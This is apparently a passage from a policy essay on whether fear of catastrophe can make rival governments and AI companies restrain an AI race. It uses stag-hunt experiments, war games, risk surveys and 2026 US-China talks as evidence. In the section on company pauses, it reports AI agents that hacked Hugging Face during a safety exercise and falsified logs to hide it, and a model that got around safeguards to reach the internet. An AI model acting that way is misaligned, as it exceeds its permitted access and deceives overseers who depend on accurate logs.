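Players can fail to cooperate even when they know exactly what is safe. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment in which students chose a level of effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) gives the details. A student's pay rose with the lowest effort anyone in the group chose and fell as his own effort rose. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

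The game is a stag hunt with seven levels of effort. In groups of 14 to 16, students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of the students had dropped to level 1, the lowest.

Students who kept the same partner did very well in the same game, and 90% of them had reached 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs after every round, choices varied without a clear trend.

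The amount of trust required explains much of this. If the only choices were 7 and 1, choosing 7 would be better when the chance that nobody else chooses 1 is above 50%. A student with one partner therefore has to be more than 50% sure of that person, while a student with 15 others who decide independently has to be more than 95% sure of each. Two governments in a long relationship resemble the fixed pairs, while many companies and smaller states together look more like the large groups. The comparison fits best if a single reckless developer could endanger everyone, because safety would then depend on the lowest effort, as pay did in the game. In related games where pay depended on the group's middle choice, nearly every group of nine settled at the level where it had started.

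In one variation relevant to verification, the experimenters removed the cost of effort, so a student who chose 7 no longer lost anything if somebody else chose 1. In the same large groups that had just failed, 96% of students chose 7 by the fifth round. Then the experimenters restored the cost, and within five rounds 84% were choosing 1, despite having cooperated almost perfectly a few minutes earlier. Their choices depended on how much a trusting player stood to lose. Early warning of a rival's cheating reduces that loss in an AI race, and an agreement that relied on such warning might fail quickly if the warning system stopped working.

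The students in these games could not talk to each other, but talking is diplomats' main tool. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that even one exchange of pledges helps when the players want the same outcome and know what it requires. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar benefit in a game with an increasing risk of collective loss. When players could tell each other how they felt about the group's prospects, the cooperative ones kept contributing for longer after the group had fallen behind, but the committed free riders did not change their behavior. If one determined racer in AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, improving everyone else's morale will not prevent it.

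### Students and states

All the players in these experiments risked very little. In van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, a student could earn between about $6 and $35 in two hours. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student an extra €20 so that nobody could lose their own money. Experiments cannot reproduce the threat of extinction, and people may treat a danger to their children quite differently from a danger to their winnings, so real leaders could be more careful than the students were.

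In other respects the students had an easier task. They all faced the same loss, believed the experimenters about the danger, and watched the wheel that decided the outcome. In an AI race, the sides may disagree about whether the danger exists, as side A and side B did in the earlier example, and no experimenter can tell them who is right. But states can inspect each other, sign treaties and punish cheats, which none of these games allowed.

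Governments also act through leaders who have to keep their jobs. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had groups elect representatives to play a collective-risk game for them, then re-elect or replace them after each game. Voters tended to prefer selfish representatives, who contributed less than their share and left fairer ones to make up nearly all of the difference. This strategy works for the selfish side as long as someone else makes up the shortfall. Two rivals who each try to make the other slow down first are likely to end up racing.

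### War games about AI

War games use more realistic players and settings. The best known on this subject is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and governments that fall behind sometimes turn to military action. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the states that most feared defeat were the most willing to attack.

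TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The players raced even though they presumably knew more about the dangers of AI than most ministers do.

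Such games are much weaker evidence than the experiments. The moderator sets many of the odds based on their own view of the world, so the outcome can reflect what the game's designers already believed. Players also lose nothing if the simulated world ends, and some may race because they find it more fun than negotiating. To isolate the effect of fear, researchers would have to run many games that differed only in how likely the players thought a catastrophe was.

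Exercises can still show what people argue about when they have to make a decision. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which the research organisation RAND asked participants to advise the American government on an imagined crisis over the development of AGI. Those who thought that AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, one so fast that the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was left.

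Another exercise began with a possible warning shot, a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* reports that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. In the first hours after an attack, neither government may know who or what caused it, and advisers who suspect the rival will argue against restraint.

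## Whether governments and developers hold this fear

The argument for restraint works only if people in power fear catastrophe more than they want to win, and can trust their rivals enough to act on that fear. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, the American and Chinese presidents met three times, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace. These events provide some evidence of what political and company leaders fear and what they will give up because of it.

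### What the experts expect

In the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years. The mean was 14.4%, because a minority gave very high figures. The median rose to 10% when the question was specifically about such an outcome resulting from humans being unable to control advanced AI, with no time limit.

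Estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament were lower. AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. For each estimate, the table shows the lowest ratio of D to W at which a side would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

| Estimate | Probability | D must be more than |
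|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 0.38% | 262 times W |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 (median) | 3% | 32 times W |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | 19 times W |
| AI researchers on loss of control, 2023 (median) | 10% | 9 times W |
| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | 14.4% | 6 times W |

If Papenhausen is right that D is at least 99W, every estimate except the superforecasters' is high enough for restraint. If D is 9W, his more conservative ratio, only the mean is clearly high enough, and the median for loss of control is exactly at the threshold.

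These figures probably understate p, the chance of catastrophe once somebody has built superintelligence. A forecaster who says 0.38% may doubt that anyone will build it this century. If he puts the chance of that at 20%, and thinks only superintelligence could cause extinction, his p is 1.9% and the ratio he needs falls from 262 to about 52. But the figures also include danger that would remain even if the two sides held back.

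The tournament's participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, but their estimates of the danger hardly converged. A president can find serious forecasters who think the danger is tiny to support racing, or serious researchers who think it is enormous to support stopping.

A high estimate of the risk does not guarantee restraint either. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that AI would go very badly at 25%. At that probability, D only needs to exceed 3W for mutual restraint to be better than racing alone, yet he kept building AI. His choice is consistent with his estimate if he expected others to race anyway, or thought Anthropic's systems were safer than theirs.

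### What Washington and Beijing agreed

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that worry about AI grew in Washington and Beijing after April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold new talks on AI safety.

The US and China went a little further when Xi visited Washington in September. The White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for telling each other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean the two governments agreed to discuss systems far better than humans. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define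 an incident.

In its account of the same meeting, the Chinese government wrote that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on risks and benefits, and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and that AI must stay under human control. These are aims, whereas the Americans announced procedures. The Chinese government did not say what either country should do to keep AI under human control, the aim most relevant to an accident that would harm both.

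Neither government promised to slow anything down. Lonergan, writing in the defence publication War on the Rocks (2026), argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the chance of a war that neither wants. The September agreement is not arms control, because it leaves both countries free to develop whatever they like, does not change the balance between them, and includes no verification or enforcement.

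Lonergan draws a comparison with the American–Soviet hotline of 1963, which the United States used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one of them. But they can still give early warning, because when a state departs from what its rival has come to expect, the rival can see that something has changed.

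The comparison also suggests that the shared accident the two governments have in mind is an accidental war. According to Lonergan, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started one between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. Both governments can fear a repeat without believing that superintelligence could escape human control, and a hotline is a cheap and sensible response to that fear.

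Some Americans want the talks so they can learn about China's AI, a reason unrelated to shared danger. Jeannette Chu, a former diplomat in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue shows the United States where China is going with AI, and asked how Americans could otherwise understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A government with that motive would attend the talks but would not restrain its own AI development.

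### What happened in November

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next exchange would take place around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted.

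Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

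Bessent described one concrete result of the talks to the broadcaster CNBC, an agreement between the two presidents that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that both governments left this agreement out of every written statement they released after the talks. Neither has explained how anyone would verify compliance. The agreement resembles one the two countries made in 2024, that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

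A promise of this kind might mean giving up a military advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. He worries that commanders without clear limits will rely on the machine's recommendation under pressure, with a human involved only in name. For now, each country can decide what counts as a major operation and how much a human has to do.

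Bessent also said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, called the presidents' meeting the friendliest of the year but did not think it would change the American decision to compete.

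### What the two presidents seem to fear

Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". These remarks suggest he thinks the gain from winning is large and the chance of mutual loss is small. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, said the dialogue with China must not drift towards global governance.

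The administration recognises some dangers but draws a different conclusion from them, one that matches Tan's saviour premium. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent thinks American companies have to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Chinese officials talk more about control. The revised AI safety framework that Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025 lists loss of control as a danger. At Davos in January 2025, the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang used the image of brakes too, but he said a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence. So even in their more cautious statements, officials assume that China will accelerate, and the country's latest five-year plan calls on it to "seize the commanding heights" of science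 and technology.

It is hard to know how much fear lies behind these statements. Chinese leaders see AI as a danger to both the Party's rule and international security, and "human control" might refer to either. They also have a reason to recommend caution even if they are not afraid. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, as VOA reported in an article on the incident channel. Washington will therefore discount Chinese calls for caution, and Beijing has just as good a reason to discount American calls, because they come with tighter limits on chips.

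### What voters want

Leaders might also hold back because voters tell them to. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. A president who slowed AI down would probably not offend most voters.

But people can be concerned about AI for many reasons. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters in both parties opposed unlimited data-centre building, and communities near the sites complain mainly of pollution and noise. Moving a data centre elsewhere would satisfy these communities without making a catastrophe less likely. Trump replied that communities should make the companies pay but not turn them away.

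Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded to the larger danger of humans losing control of superintelligence. After Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of it in a November essay, she called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Public concern of other kinds could help such a proposal by making restraint politically easier. That concern may also explain Trump's sudden interest in guardrails, which came after a poor election for his party and a series of technology outages that had led him to replace his cyber director.

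### Why the companies paused

AI companies have given up more than governments, though only for weeks at a time. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first pauses, in which OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions.

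| Pause | What came before it | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning |
| Anthropic, August | Unauthorised actions online by agents in tests | Some reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI, September | An internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks |

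None of these pauses was conditional on a rival doing the same. In the first three, a company stopped work that had just gone wrong. That shows concern about accidents, but a chemical plant will also shut down a production line after a fire without anyone there fearing a national disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic had customers, regulators and courts to consider, which would be reason enough for a short pause even if nobody at either company believed AI could cause human extinction.

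The incidents matter to the argument because they were small losses of control. Companies whose own agents escaped from a test did stop, which counts against the idea that nobody in a race can risk stopping. OpenAI said its September pause set it back against competitors. But a company can stop for a few weeks without giving up the race, so the pauses don't refute Tan's claim that limited disasters leave the race unchanged.

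Amodei said that no incident had caused Anthropic's delay in November and that the company wanted higher standards of security and alignment (making a model's goals match its makers' intentions) before training its next model. The delay covers pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei admitted that these would make up for part of the lost time. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

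### What the delay cost Anthropic

If Anthropic cared only about money, a six-week delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of catastrophe from, say, 10% to about 7%. This rough calculation uses the company from the earlier example, which is worth 1 today, 10 if it wins safely and nothing after a catastrophe. It also assumes that the company stays at 1 if it loses safely and that the delay lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 48%. Cutting the risk by that much is a lot to expect from six weeks of safety work. If these estimates are roughly right, Amodei either cares about more than the company's value or had commercial reasons to wait.

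There were several possible commercial reasons. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Each generation of models costs far more than the last, and the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues that investors can more easily see a path to profit if the companies slow down. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The company also joined a major stock index and received a favourable broker's report that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they can't have considered it a great sacrifice.

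David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view. The argument over AI is public, and most people are wary of the industry. Self-interest also shapes opposition to a slowdown. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, rejected calls to slow down while his company sold the chips that a slower industry would not need.

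Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a rush towards self-improving superintelligence. His decision was easier to interpret because he left before his shares had vested and had nothing obvious to gain from the accusation.

### Waiting for the others

The heads of the companies have asked for something that looks a lot like a stag hunt. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The evaluators would see a great deal but would not necessarily slow the company down, and the steps that would slow it down depended on other companies and governments.

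Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier development, and he promised to accept evaluators. By the end of the day, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. A few days later, however, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns. He apparently thought each company could manage the safety of its own models. That would be enough if carelessness were the only source of danger and every company were careful.

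By November both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for rules that would bind everyone. Amodei wrote that only a law could ensure that all companies complied. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also wanted Congress to slow AI's self-improvement and the progress of the most powerful models. A regulator could, for example, bar a company from training a model past a certain level of ability until the company had adequate safeguards. He also proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor, compared with the 14 days Anthropic accepted for itself.

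Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety methods improved. They wanted common standards so that careful companies would not lose to reckless ones. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, because competitors who agree to produce less may be breaking antitrust law.

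OpenAI also says that it would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control by building it. Taken literally, this would be a promise to hold back whatever anyone else did, as in a harmony game. It is easier to believe that OpenAI would stop if the others did, because a company willing to stop regardless would have less need of common standards.

A company that merely wanted its rivals to slow down might ask for the same laws. Amodei's proposals are at least specific enough to hurt Anthropic, since they would let a regulator block its models. Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce their limit or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. They propose to measure a model's intelligence by how well it predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes models hard to compare. Companies would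 therefore struggle to tell whether a rival was keeping to the limit.

### How to tell whether fear is working

Concern may be rising and bringing governments closer to restraining themselves. Trump resisted new guardrails in September but announced joint ones in November, and the companies went from pausing after accidents to delaying a model when there had been no accident. Alternatively, warnings may be becoming so familiar that leaders repeat them while the race continues. The new limits on chips and the continued building of data centres fit this second reading.

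The record so far can't settle the question, partly because rising fear may have no visible effect for a long time. If D is nine times W, a leader whose estimate of the danger rose from 2% to 8% would still gain by racing alone. At 12%, he would still need to be 81% confident that his rival would hold back too, as calculated earlier for equal W and L, and nothing agreed in 2026 could give either president that much confidence. A government that was frightened but distrusted its rival would also restrict the rival's access to chips and build more data centres, as an unworried one would.

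The most informative evidence is how each side responds when a rival visibly slows down. A side that fears mutual loss more than it values winning should slow down too once it is confident the pause is real, while one that doesn't will use the pause to get ahead. Anthropic's pause in August followed OpenAI's, but Anthropic was dealing with incidents of its own and would probably have stopped anyway. The delay in November is a cleaner test for its competitors because no accident gave them a separate reason to stop.

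Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January. If Anthropic keeps waiting while rivals release stronger models, its fear of mutual loss outweighs at least some of its fear of losing to them. If it resumes on schedule with its standards unmet, six weeks was about the longest delay it was willing to accept.

A useful early sign of whether governments hold this fear would be what they require of their own AI companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the incident channel can't work properly until both countries make their major AI companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. Reporting would expose failures that each government would prefer to keep from the other. A government that wanted the channel only for show, or to learn about its rival, would put off requiring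 these reports.

An offer to exchange limits would be stronger evidence of this fear. The United States could offer to relax some of its chip controls and open its largest training runs to inspection if China accepted inspections too. Either country could propose a cap on training that applied only while the other kept to it. Both would be giving up something they could otherwise use to win. At the time of the Shenzhen summit, neither government had publicly made such an offer. The presidents had been able to promise guardrails without giving up any chips or training time.
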